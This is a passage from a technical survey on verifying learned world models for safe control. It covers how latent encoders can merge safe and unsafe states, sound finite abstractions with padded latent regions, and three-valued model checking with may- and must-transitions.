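| Task | Latent states | Label bits + learned bits | Estimated L_P | Failure | Discounted value |
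|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 3 + 6 | 0.40 | unsafe position or angle during the episode | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 4 + 6 | 0.38 | episode ends before the car reaches the goal | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 8 + 5 | 0.65 | episode ends before the arm reaches the goal | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 7 + 7 | 0.13 | episode ends without a safe landing | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 5 + 8 | 0.54 | episode ends with the arm at an unsafe angle | 0.035 |

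These values discount later failures, so they are not failure probabilities. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37 and one after 500 steps as less than 0.01. A small value can mean that failures are rare or that they come late. In every task except CartPole, a failure counts only when the episode ends.

The estimated losses are also far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 times L_P, or 13 for LunarLander and 64 for Acrobot, while the distance can never exceed 1. The true losses may be much smaller, since the estimates include ordinary randomness, but the experiments do not show how much smaller. A bound of 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.001, less than a hundredth of the best estimate in the table.

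Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward that the latent policy earned in the environment with the value computed for the latent MDP. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. This is useful evidence about rewards, but it doesn't test the label predictions directly. The experiments show that one can train a label-respecting finite model of a small control task and run a verification algorithm on it, but they don't yet show that the algorithm's results are close to the true values.

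### Encoders trained on rewards or predictions

Without reserved bits, whether an encoder keeps a label depends on what its training rewards. The theory of the VAE-MDP extends a framework from 2019 called DeepMDP, whose guarantees concern rewards and transitions and not labels. Delgrange and colleagues define a reward-based distance alongside the label-based one:

d(s, t) = (1 − γ) × |R(s) − R(t)| + γ × W(s, t),

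where R is the reward under the fixed policy. If every state of the six-state system gives the same reward, all six are at distance 0 from one another, and an encoder that merges them, including the unsafe s5, is perfect by this standard.

A penalty for being in s5 would separate it only weakly from the other states. The theory scales rewards to a range of length 1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible difference in reward therefore adds 0.01 to the distance between two states that behave alike afterwards, whereas a difference in labels makes the distance 1. With only the penalty, an encoder that treats distances of 0.01 as negligible would merge the unsafe state with a safe one.

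Many of the strongest planning agents have encoders of this general type. Kim arranges world models on a scale from those that reconstruct their observations to those that keep only what affects the expected reward, and places MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 near the latter end. The training objective doesn't require such a model to represent "unsafe" unless being unsafe lowers the expected reward.

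An encoder trained on prediction instead of reward can still drop a label that makes little difference to future observations. An overheated motor may look just like a cool one on camera until it fails, and if failures are rare in the data, the encoder loses little predictive accuracy by ignoring the temperature. If the builder has a temperature reading, reserving a bit of the latent state for "overheated" solves the problem. No training objective can recover the temperature if the encoder's inputs contain no information about it.

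### Automata from clustered hidden states

An older way to get a finite model from a recurrent network is to extract an automaton from its hidden states. This method runs the network on many inputs, records its hidden vectors, and groups them by clustering or by rounding them to a limited set of values. Each group becomes a state of the automaton, which has a transition from one state to another if the recorded vectors move between those groups in that direction.

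Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use an autoencoder with rounded codes to discretise the hidden states of recurrent policies. Their method requires a known environment with finitely many states. This makes labels easy to handle, because they belong to the environment's states and rounding affects only the policy's memory. In a learned world model, the hidden vector represents the environment itself, so rounding it can merge a safe situation with an unsafe one.

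Clusters formed without labels, as in the recent studies described earlier, can also mix vectors with different labels. A builder can avoid this by dividing the recorded vectors by label, then clustering each group separately. Each new vector must likewise be sorted by label before it is matched to the nearest cluster in that label's group. This amounts to adding reserved bits to a clustering method.

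Even with correct labels, the extracted automaton would not be a sound basis for proof, because it is built from recordings and lacks any move that did not occur in them. An existential abstraction includes every possible move. If the system can go from s3 to s4 but did not do so during the recording, "always not unsafe" may hold in the automaton and fail in the system.

### When the policy keeps changing

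The guarantee of a VAE-MDP or WAE-MDP applies to one latent policy and the states it visits. If the agent keeps learning, the stationary distribution changes and L_P must be measured again. In the 2026 paper on foundation world models, Delgrange criticises current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored state space.

The paper proposes separate estimates for different parts of the state space, which the agent updates as it collects data. A planner could then look many steps ahead where the model is reliable and only a few where it is not. In the warehouse example, the verifier would mark the rarely used shortcut as uncertified instead of accepting the prediction that it is safe. Local estimates would address the main weakness of an average bound, but they would still need data from the dangerous regions.

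Delgrange also suggests building on *safe policy improvement*, in which an agent keeps a set of world models consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in every one of them. The paper cites *Deep SPI*, by Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, which brings safe policy improvement theorems to deep reinforcement learning. Delgrange says there is still no practical algorithm that also uses the world model to choose actions.

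The paper describes a loop between a language model and a model checker for situations that no existing model covers. The language model proposes a requirement and writes a small program that describes how the unfamiliar part of the environment works. The checker tests the program against the requirement and returns any counterexample to the language model, which tries again. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification can become a bottleneck. The paper presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

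A requirement written during operation may contain a proposition, such as "corridor blocked", that has no bit in the latent code. If a program can compute the proposition from the concrete state, the builder can append a reserved bit without retraining the encoder, and the partition respects the new label immediately. The extra bit doubles the number of possible codes, and the transition model needs retraining because it has never predicted that bit.

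## What if the encoder has already merged states with different labels?

If the encoder has given a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, no partition of the latent space can separate them. The builder then has to label that latent state cautiously, change the encoder or add a sensor. An abstract state can be mixed for three reasons, and they call for different remedies:

- The encoder maps situations with different labels to one latent state. Any abstract state that contains this latent state is mixed, however small the builder makes it.
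- The abstract state is a cell that covers latent states on both sides of a label boundary.
- The label itself is uncertain, for example because it comes from a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

Splitting the abstract state helps only when a cell crosses a boundary. Merged situations stay merged, and doubtful labels stay doubtful in smaller cells.

### Cells that cross a label boundary

Suppose a slanted straight line separates safe from unsafe latent states in two dimensions, and the builder uses a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The line enters a new cell whenever it crosses one of the 99 vertical or 99 horizontal lines inside the grid, and it can cross each only once. It therefore passes through at most 1 + 99 + 99 = 199 cells, about 2% of the 10,000, and only these can mix safe and unsafe states. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 the limit is 1,999 cells, or 0.2%. A finer grid has more mixed cells,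 but they make up a smaller share of the total.

Boundary cells are much more common in high dimensions. With 26 dimensions and ten intervals per coordinate, a flat boundary that runs diagonally through the middle of the grid crosses about 60% of the cells. Compressing the state first avoids this, but then the encoder may merge states with different labels.

### Labels that the encoder has lost

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists three reasons a model can fail to distinguish different physical situations: the observation is insufficient, the model loses a critical feature in compression, or it fails to integrate the history correctly.

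*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the observations are insufficient to tell safe states from unsafe ones. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. A colour camera shows melting but not temperature. With a world model trained on colour images alone, the safety controller failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it prevented overheating in every trial.

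In the other task, a latent state can have the right label and still merge situations with different futures. The robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. Before anything spills, "spilled" is false in both cases, so the label is correct. But only the full bottle can spill, and the camera cannot show which one the robot is holding, so a sound finite model needs transitions for both possibilities.

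Mootz and colleagues study a feature that is visible in the camera images but missing from the latent state. In their navigation task, a ball moves through a maze that contains a randomly placed block. To test whether an encoder keeps the block's position, they built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in that position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. An encoder trained without safety labels gave the two scenes in a pair almost identical latent vectors. The median distance between them was about 0.001% of the median distance between scenes from different pairs.

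They also measure how often labels mix across a whole dataset. They group the latent vectors into 100 cells and the actions into nine bins, and define the *overlap* as the fraction of safe transitions that have the same cell and bin as a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision for each combination of cell and bin must reject at least this fraction of safe transitions to reject every hazardous one in the data.

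| Encoder | Overlap, 100 cells | Overlap, 200 cells | Scene pairs in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 96–97% | 84–86% | 100% |
| Trained on prediction and labels together | 94–96% | 78–81% | 98% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on labels | 44–46% | 37% | 9% |

The lower overlap with 200 cells is weak evidence that splitting helps, because smaller cells contain fewer recorded transitions. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The scene pairs are a better test of whether the encoder has kept the block.

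The separate encoder reads the same images and keeps the feature that the first encoder dropped, so a builder can sometimes recover a lost label without retraining the world model. The builder could add this encoder's output to the abstract state, but the transition model would then have to predict that output too.

A feature that the encoder drops can also become more dangerous over time. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system with two coordinates and an encoder that keeps only the first. The hidden coordinate grows exponentially unless it starts at zero, and the system becomes unsafe when that coordinate is large enough. With no control input, the visible coordinate stays constant, and the latent model predicts it perfectly. Two runs can therefore have the same latent states and actions even though one stays safe forever and the other becomes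 arbitrarily unsafe.

In this system, every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe situation, so a sound finite model would have to label every abstract state unsafe and could not be used to prove safety. If the hidden coordinate shrinks over time instead, a finite safety margin can cover it. *Latent Safety Filters* calls the required margin the *fiber defect*, which is the largest amount by which safety can fall below a reference value among reachable situations with the same latent state.

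### Why compression gives a latent state several successors

Reed and colleagues build a finite model that remains sound when the encoder merges states. Their system has a fixed controller and possibly unknown dynamics, and the method learns from recorded pairs of successive states. The system must reach a goal region while staying in a given domain and avoiding unsafe regions.

In one of their examples, a system with two coordinates evolves by

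x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y,

and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next latent state is z′ = x′ + y′ = 1.1x, which depends on x and not just on z. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z′ = 1.1 and the second to z′ = 0. The latent state therefore has a set of successors:

g(z) = the encodings of f(x), for all states x that the encoder maps to z,

where f is the original dynamics. A model that predicts a single successor would leave out real behaviour, and the finite model could then give a false proof.

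To learn this set, Reed and colleagues add an unobserved coordinate c that determines which successor occurs. In the example, c could be x itself. A neural network infers c from the original states in the training data. Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function and its uncertainty, then predicts the next latent state from z and c. The method takes the range of predictions over all values of c and widens it by a bound on the regression error.

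### Mapping labelled regions into latent space

To map the unsafe and goal regions into latent space, Reed and colleagues draw many points from each convex region, encode them and take the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the encoded points. They then pad this hull by a distance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the padded hull contains the encoding of every point in the region. Under their formula for ε, quadrupling the number of samples halves the padding when the latent space is two-dimensional. The experiments use 500,000 samples.

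The encoder is an *input convex* network, which means each output is a convex function of the input. Its activations are strictly increasing, its weight matrices have full rank, and its first and skip layers never merge two inputs. According to the paper, these properties ensure that the edge of an encoded region comes from the edge of the original region, so the samples only have to cover the original edge well. They should also ensure that the states that the encoder maps to the same latent point form a connected set.

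These restrictions are not quite enough. With softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), the network

softplus(x) + softplus(−x)

on inputs (x, y) can meet all of them, with y entering the first layer and having zero weight in the next. Its output is the same for x and −x, so most outputs come from two separate lines. Its smallest value, at x = 0, can come from the middle of a region rather than from the edge. The paper also suggests checking that the network's matrix of derivatives has full rank. This network fails that check at x = 0, so builders should treat it as a requirement. Disconnected sets only make the predicted successors less precise, but the sampling bound relies on the claim about edges.

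The method uses the padded hulls to overapproximate the unsafe region and underapproximate the goal region. The latent unsafe region is the union of the padded hulls of all unsafe regions, so it contains every latent point that an unsafe state can map to. The latent goal region is the unpadded hull of the encoded goal points minus the padded hulls of everything outside the goal, so no state outside the goal maps into it.

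Suppose the encoder is z = x + y, states lie in the unit square, and a state is unsafe when both coordinates are between 0.4 and 0.6. The unsafe region covers 4% of the square, and its latent values run from 0.8 to 1.2. But 36% of all states have latent values in that range, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a cautious finite model has to treat all of them as unsafe.

If the same region were the goal, the latent goal would be empty, because every value from 0.8 to 1.2 also comes from states outside the region. If the goal were instead the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, its latent values would run from 1.6 to 2. Values above 1.8 come only from goal states, so the latent goal would cover half of the real one.

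### From latent regions to a verdict

Reed and colleagues next divide the latent domain into cells so that each cell lies either wholly inside or outside each mapped region. They add one abstract state to represent everything outside the latent domain. They treat this state as unsafe, and no run can leave it.

Their software for computing transitions needs rectangular cells, which can't follow the edges of the mapped regions exactly. The implementation therefore applies the "may" rule to the latent unsafe region and the "must" rule to the latent goal, and uses a finer grid near the edges to reduce the loss of precision.

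By Lemma 2, any state within the reachable domain that maps into the latent domain belongs to the original domain. The lemma also guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that every unsafe state maps to an unsafe cell and only goal states map to goal cells. The finite model can still mix encodings of safe and unsafe states in one cell, but it labels that cell unsafe, which prevents false proofs.

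One cell has a transition to another if the widened range of its predicted successors intersects the other. Then, by Theorem 2, if all abstract runs from a cell satisfy the requirement, so does the real run from every state in the domain that maps to that cell, with confidence at least 1 − δ. As in any existential abstraction, the cells along a real run form an abstract run. By Lemma 2, if the real run violates the requirement, so does that abstract run.

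The model checker sorts the cells into three sets:

- *yes*: every abstract run from the cell satisfies the requirement.
- *no*: no abstract run from the cell satisfies it.
- *unknown*: all other cells.

Only the "yes" set comes with a guarantee about the real system. A "no" cell may contain safe starting states, because the latent unsafe region also covers safe situations. In the six-dimensional study with an obstacle, about 40% of simulated runs that started in "no" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

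The method also extends to requirements in linear temporal logic, where it treats each proposition and its negation as in the may-and-must translation.

### Results in three, six and 26 dimensions

All the case studies compress the system to two dimensions. The averages over five trials were:

| System | Fitting the latent dynamics | Building the finite model | Latent volume in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
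| 3D | 36 s | 495 s | 99.999% |
| 6D, no obstacle | 40 s | 1,817 s | 100% |
| 6D, with obstacle | 40 s | 4,227 s | 47% |
| 26D | 63 s | 6,239 s | 48% |

Training the encoder took a further 126 seconds in the 3D study and 503 seconds in the 26D study. The results with the 6D obstacle varied considerably, with standard deviations of 11 percentage points for the verified volume and 4,266 seconds for the construction time.

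The 3D system rotates its first two coordinates and shrinks all distances from the origin by 30% at each step. Every run reaches the goal, a small cube around the origin, within six steps, so the correct answer is 100%. A finite model built from data in the original three dimensions could not prove this. Its error bounds created transitions from cells to themselves, and the checker could not rule out runs that stay in such a cell forever. A finite model built in the original space from the exact dynamics also gave 100%.

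The 6D system adds three numbers that depend on the third coordinate, so it has no new independent dimensions. Compression helped here. A coarse model in the original space took 3,064 seconds and verified only the states already in the goal.

The obstacle occupies less than 1% of the cube formed by the three independent coordinates, yet the verified volume falls from 100% to 47%. Part of this drop is real, because runs that start further out can pass through the obstacle. But some simulated runs avoid the obstacle in the original space and cross it in latent space, because the encoder has merged their states with obstacle states or placed them inside the padded hull. The method has to count those states as unsafe.

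In the 26D study, a robot navigates around obstacles using a neural controller. The robot's state consists of two position coordinates and 24 distance readings. With the obstacles and goal fixed, the position largely determines the readings, so a two-dimensional latent space suits the problem. The learned space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The study shows that the method can handle many redundant measurements, but it provides little evidence about systems with 26 independent dimensions or about camera images.

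The table also gives volumes as shares of latent space. An encoder can stretch some regions and squeeze others, so 48% of the latent volume may not correspond to 48% of the robot's starting positions.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Reed and colleagues assume that the domain, the goal and each unsafe region are convex. A builder could cover an irregular hazard with several convex pieces, but this is difficult for a hazard defined only by example images. The method also requires the set of states the system can reach in one step from the domain. Their experiments use the domain itself as this set, which is valid only if the system never leaves the domain.

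The transitions are sound only if the bound on the regression error is correct. This bound depends on how smooth the dynamics are, and the builder has to assume or estimate their smoothness when the system is unknown. The paper assumes that the true function is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of one that fits its Gaussian process. For continuous dynamics such a function exists, but it may be so irregular that the correct error bound is too large to be useful. In the 26D study, the distance readings also jump at the edges of obstacles, and the authors rely on the extra coordinate c to cover these jumps.

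The confidence level refers to the sampling that produced the latent regions. At 99.99% confidence, the construction has at most a 0.01% chance of missing part of a region. If it does, a "yes" may be wrong for many runs, not just one in 10,000. The domain, unsafe regions and goal come from separate constructions, so a cautious builder would add their failure probabilities.

The method covers deterministic systems with a fixed controller. Reed and colleagues leave noise and the design of new controllers as open questions. They also acknowledge that the convexity requirement limits what the encoder can represent. *Latent Safety Filters* notes that restricting the type of encoder doesn't help a builder who already has a trained one.

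### Other ways to carry labels into latent space

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies to safety the same cautious rule that Reed and colleagues apply to the goal: a latent point counts as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the paper's collision-avoidance example, the encoder reduces the six coordinates of two vehicles to three numbers: their relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. Safety depends only on the distance between the vehicles, so this encoder never merges safe and unsafe states. But Lutkus, Wang and colleagues chose this encoder by hand, and the paper gives no procedure for computing the safe latent points of a learned encoder.

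In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) enclose the output of a learned encoder without sampling. They represent a set of possible states as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, and for each network layer they compute a new zonotope guaranteed to contain that layer's possible outputs. The same calculation could enclose an unsafe region with certainty instead of high confidence. Reed and colleagues mention deterministic methods as an alternative but describe them as much less efficient.

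Wu and colleagues apply their method to uncertainty about the current state, in a simulation where a drone with a hanging load had to fly through a gate. The drone avoided collisions in all five attempts when the controller checked the whole set of possible states, but in only one of five when it checked a single state. The enclosure is sound, but the safety functions in latent space are linear fits to data, and the latent model's prediction errors were too large for a formal guarantee about the drone.

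If the unsafe region has no usable description, the builder may have to learn the label. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the latent vectors of images labelled by a simulator. *Conformal calibration* then sets the classifier's threshold using unsafe examples held out of training. If new unsafe examples come from the same distribution, the threshold limits the probability of accepting one to about δ. This guarantee is weaker than Lemma 2, which covers every state in an unsafe region at once.

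Overall accuracy can hide how uncertain a learned label is. Kim and colleagues report that a classifier using only colour images was right 87% of the time in the wax task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe examples, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Calibration has a similar weakness if the encoder has lost a feature. In the maze task, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. The filter on the encoder trained without labels met this target, accepting 1.8% overall. But that encoder did not represent the block, and the filter accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused.

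## What can model checking still conclude when some labels are unknown?

Model checking can still prove or refute a requirement if the answer does not depend on the unknown labels. The builder labels a mixed state "unknown" instead of deciding whether it counts as safe or unsafe, and the checker returns true, false or unknown. The may-and-must translation of Peper and colleagues already gives trustworthy proofs, but a failed check can mean either a real violation or a finite model that is too coarse. Three-valued checking returns false in the first case and unknown in the second.

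### Partial Kripke structures

*Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) is about checking systems too large to explore completely. Its *partial Kripke structure* is a Kripke structure in which each proposition can be true, false or unknown in each state. In an abstract state, "unknown" means that only some of the state's members satisfy the proposition.

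The rules for combining these values use the order false < unknown < true:

- *not* p: true and false change places, and unknown stays unknown.
- p *and* q: the smaller of the two values.
- p *or* q: the larger of the two values.
- *next* p: the value of p in the next state.
- *always* p: the smallest value of p along the run.
- *eventually* p: the largest value of p along the run.
- p *until* q: for each position, take the smallest of q's value there and p's values at all earlier positions. The result is the largest of these numbers over all positions.

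A requirement's value on the whole model is its smallest value over all runs from the initial states. "False and unknown" is false, because the unknown part cannot change the result, but "true and unknown" is unknown.

The rule for *until* can give a definite answer even when several labels are unknown. Suppose the requirement is "safe until goal", and a run begins as follows:

| Position | "Safe" | "Goal" | Value for this position |
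|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | unknown | true | true |

The value for position 2 is true because "goal" is true there and "safe" is true at both earlier positions. The largest value in the last column is true, so the run satisfies the requirement. If "safe" were unknown at position 1 as well, the value for position 2 would drop to unknown, and so would the verdict.

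### What a definite verdict guarantees

A structure N is *more complete* than a structure M if their states, including the initial ones, can be paired to meet two conditions. Paired states must agree on every label that is true or false in M, though a label unknown in M can have any value in N. They must also be able to match each other's moves, as in a bisimulation. Bruns and Godefroid prove that a verdict of true or false in M also holds in every more complete structure. This is because replacing an unknown value with true or false never changes a result that was already definite. Their theorem covers a small logic about next steps, but Godefroid notes in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that it extends to the μ-calculus, which includes LTL, CTL and CTL\*.

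The original application was partial exploration. Bruns and Godefroid represent all unexplored states by a single state where every proposition is unknown and the only transition leads back to itself. An explored state with an unexplored move gets a transition to this state. A builder could treat Delgrange's warehouse shortcut the same way, replacing the part of latent space that has too little data with one unknown state. Any requirement the checker still proves would then not depend on the world model's predictions about the shortcut.

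### Two runs of an ordinary model checker

A builder does not need a special tool to get a three-valued verdict. Bruns and Godefroid (2000), in *Generalized Model Checking*, show that two runs of an ordinary model checker are enough:

1. Put the requirement in negation normal form, and treat "p" and "not p" as two separate propositions.
2. In the *pessimistic* run, count both of them as false wherever p is unknown. If the requirement holds, the verdict is true.
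3. In the *optimistic* run, count both of them as true wherever p is unknown. If the requirement fails, the verdict is false.
4. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

The pessimistic run is the same as the may-and-must translation. The optimistic run swaps "may" and "must", so that "p" becomes may-p and "not p" becomes "not must-p". If a requirement fails even when every doubtful label counts in its favour, the doubtful labels cannot be the cause. Preparing the two structures takes time proportional to their size, so three-valued checking has the same complexity as ordinary checking. Dedicated tools also exist, such as *3vLTL* (2023), which generates automata for three-valued LTL.

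In the six-state example, the grouping A = {s1}, B = {s2}, C = {s3, s4, s5} and D = {s6} makes "unsafe" unknown in C. For "always not unsafe", the pessimistic run fails on the path A, B, C, and the optimistic run succeeds because no abstract state is definitely unsafe. The verdict is therefore unknown, which is the only right answer for a finite model that the basic system and the variant share.

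The same model is still enough to prove "not unsafe, and next not unsafe" for both systems. This property concerns only the first two states of each run, which lie in A and B, where the labels are definite. The checker succeeds both times, so the verdict is true.

### Must- and may-transitions

Splitting C into {s3, s4} and {s5} removes the unknown label. The pessimistic and optimistic runs are then identical, and both return the path {s1}, {s2}, {s3, s4}, {s5}, which is spurious in the basic system. Accepting this path without checking it would give the verdict "false", which is incorrect.

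The guarantee doesn't apply here because the moves match in only one direction: {s3, s4} can move to {s5}, but s3 cannot move to s5. Under existential abstraction, transitions can be as uncertain as labels. Godefroid therefore uses two kinds of transition from an abstract state A to an abstract state B:

- a *may-transition*, if at least one member of A can move to a member of B;
- a *must-transition*, if every member of A can move to a member of B.

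Every must-transition is also a may-transition. The may-transitions are those of existential abstraction, so every concrete move has a matching may-transition. A path of must-transitions from an initial abstract state always has a concrete counterpart, as any path does in a bisimulation quotient.

The checker must examine every path of may-transitions to prove a requirement about all runs, and must find a violation along must-transitions to refute one. For a safety requirement, that violation can be a finite path to a definitely unsafe state. In the basic system, {s3, s4} has may-transitions to {s1} and {s5} but no must-transitions, since s3 and s4 have no common destination. The checker can't prove "always not unsafe", because a may-path leads to {s5}, and can't refute it, because the must-path from the start ends at {s3, s4}. The verdict is unknown again, this time because of the transitions.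 The variant gives the same result, since its extra move from s3 to s4 only adds a may-transition from {s3, s4} to itself.

May-transitions and must-transitions swap roles when a requirement is that some run exists. Proving that some run reaches the charging station requires a path of must-transitions, and refuting it requires showing that no path of may-transitions gets there. Godefroid's printed version of the two-run reduction uses may-transitions in every pessimistic run. This is correct for requirements about all runs, but it would wrongly prove that the basic system can reach a charging station at s5.

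Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2003) prove in *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models* that unknown labels and uncertain transitions are equally expressive, by translating each into the other. To turn labels into transitions, they add one new state and draw an arrow named p to it from every state where p is true or unknown. The arrow is a must-transition if p is true and only a may-transition if p is unknown. The translated model's size is proportional to the original's, so a tool that handles one kind of uncertainty can also handle the other.

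### When a mixed state is harmless

A mixed state does not affect the verdict if no may-path from the start leads to it. Suppose the builder groups the basic system as {s1, s2, s3}, {s4, s5} and {s6}. The abstract state {s4, s5} is mixed, but the only transition from {s1, s2, s3} leads back to {s1, s2, s3}, so the checker proves "always not unsafe". In the variant, the move from s3 to s4 creates a may-transition into the mixed state, and the verdict becomes unknown.

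A mixed state can also be reachable and still not affect the verdict. In the earlier grouping with C = {s3, s4, s5}, if "goal" is true only in s2, every run satisfies "not unsafe until goal" at B, before it reaches C. The verdict is therefore true in both versions of the system. The builder doesn't need to split C to check this requirement, but would have to split it to settle "always not unsafe".

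### Why one fixed value per mixed state is unsound

Accepting a requirement because it passes the checker once with p true in the mixed state and once with p false can produce a false proof. Suppose a warning lamp blinks, so the concrete system alternates between a state where "lit" is true and one where it is false. The builder merges the two into a single abstract state with a transition to itself. The requirement "always lit, or always not lit" then passes both times, although the blinking lamp violates it.

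If "lit" is true in the abstract state, the first half of the requirement holds, and if it is false, the second half holds, so the requirement passes either way. Yet the real lamp violates it. The check misses this because it assumes that the abstract state has the same label on every visit, when one visit may stand for the lit state and the next for the dark one.

The pessimistic and optimistic runs avoid this error because they treat "lit" and "not lit" as separate propositions. In the pessimistic run both are false, so both halves of the requirement fail. In the optimistic run both are true, so the requirement holds. The runs disagree, so the verdict is correctly unknown.

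Fixed values are appropriate when the uncertainty is about a design decision. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) defines a completion of a partial model as a choice of one value for each unknown label. In its example, the designer of a vacuum-cleaning robot has not yet decided whether the robot draws in dust while it is moving. The requirement that the robot draws in dust only after reaching the cleaning site is "possibly satisfied", and it would be proved if the designer decided against suction while moving. One value per state is right here because the decision applies every time the robot moves, but it would be wrong for a mixed state. Bruns and Godefroid's definition covers mixed states because it allows a completion to have more states than the partial model, so the blinking lamp's two-state cycle counts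 as a completion of the single abstract state.

### When "unknown" is more cautious than necessary

The three-valued rules can also return "unknown" when the finite model determines the answer. If p is unknown, so is "not p". Since "or" takes the larger of its two values, "p or not p" also comes out unknown, although it is true in every system.

This also affects useful requirements. *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking* (Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2002) gives examples with short programs that set x to 1 and y to 0, call an unknown function f, and then set x and y back to 1 and 0. The predicates are "x is odd" and "y is odd".

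In one program, the middle step replaces x by f(x) and y by f(y), so the predicates "x is odd" and "y is odd" are both unknown there. The requirement is "if y is odd at some step, then at every step x or y is odd". Before and after the middle step, x is odd and y is not. So y can be odd only in the middle, and if it is, x or y is odd at every step. The requirement therefore holds whatever f does, but three-valued model checking returns "unknown".

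In another program, the middle step sets x to 2f(x), which is even. The requirement is "y is eventually odd, and at every step x is odd or y is even". The first part holds only if y is odd in the middle step, and the second only if y is even there. No function f can satisfy both, but the three-valued verdict is again unknown.

Bruns and Godefroid (2000) propose a more exact definition, the *thorough* semantics. A requirement is true if all completions of the partial model satisfy it, false if none does, and unknown only if some do and others don't. *Generalized model checking* checks whether at least one completion satisfies a given requirement. If none does, the thorough verdict is false.

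### What the more exact answer costs

Proving that every completion satisfies a requirement on runs takes fairly little computation. Godefroid and Jagadeesan's 2002 method searches for an abstract run that violates the requirement under some choice of the unknown labels, and the choice can differ each time the run visits the same state. The search takes time proportional to the size of the finite model, and it is no harder than ordinary LTL model checking in the length of the requirement.

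A builder can get the same effect with an ordinary checker by replacing each mixed state with one copy for each label its members have, and giving every copy all the transitions of the original. This requires no new calculations about the dynamics. Each concrete run then has a matching abstract run with exactly the same labels, so a "yes" is sound. The checker can now prove "p or not p", but it still cannot prove the requirement about the blinking lamp, since a run can alternate between the two copies. A state with k unknown propositions may need up to 2ᵏ copies.

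Finding out whether any completion satisfies the requirement is much harder. A single completion has to satisfy it on all of its runs at once, so its labels must suit every way a run might branch later. Godefroid and Piterman (2009), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, show that this resembles designing a controller. If known labels represent inputs and unknown labels represent outputs, a completion that satisfies the requirement is a strategy for responding to the inputs.

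Godefroid and Piterman prove that, for LTL, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement, correcting the single exponential given earlier by Bruns and Godefroid. The time is polynomial in the size of the finite model, but the degree depends on the requirement. According to Godefroid, the time is linear in model size for safety requirements such as "always p" and quadratic for response requirements such as "always (p implies eventually q)". For CTL, the time is exponential in the length of the requirement and quadratic in the size of the model. Requirements are usually short and finite models are usually large, so model size may matter more in practice.

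Most safety requirements don't need this extra precision. Godefroid cites a result that the three-valued and thorough verdicts always agree if no proposition occurs both positively and negatively once the requirement is in negation normal form. "Always not unsafe" and "not unsafe until goal" both meet this condition. The requirements in the two-program examples don't, because "y is odd" occurs both positively and negatively in each.

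### Refinement driven by unknown verdicts

An unknown verdict also shows the builder where to refine the model. Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* describes algorithms that trace the verdict to one abstract state and one cause, either a label that is unknown in that state or a may-transition that is not a must-transition. If the cause is a label, the algorithms separate the state's members that satisfy the proposition from those that do not, and if it is a transition, they separate the members that can make the move from those that cannot. They find the cause in the finite model, whereas refinement from spurious counterexamples first has to replay a path in the concrete system.

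Two splits settle "always not unsafe" in both versions of the six-state system:

| Abstract states | Basic system | Variant | Cause of the unknown verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s1}, {s2}, {s3, s4, s5}, {s6} | unknown | unknown | "unsafe" is unknown in {s3, s4, s5} |
| {s1}, {s2}, {s3, s4}, {s5}, {s6} | unknown | unknown | only s4 can move to {s5} |
| six separate states | true | false | none |

In the last row, the variant has a must-path from {s1} through {s2}, {s3} and {s4} to {s5}, so the checker can report a real violation without further testing.

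*Abstraction-Refinement and Modularity in µ-Calculus Model Checking* (Shoham, 2009) proves that refinement of this kind always ends in a verdict of true or false if the concrete system is finite. Its refinement method splits abstract states only where the verdict is still unknown and reuses definite results from earlier rounds. Godefroid and Jagadeesan's 2002 procedure tries generalized model checking before each refinement, since an extra predicate can double the number of abstract states.

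The three-valued approach also helps with systems made of several components. Grumberg treats each component as an abstraction of the whole system, in which the other components' propositions are unknown and every transition is a may-transition, because another component might block it. A definite verdict for one component then holds for the whole system. If every component's verdict is unknown, the method combines only the parts that caused the unknown verdicts.

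### How splitting can lose an answer

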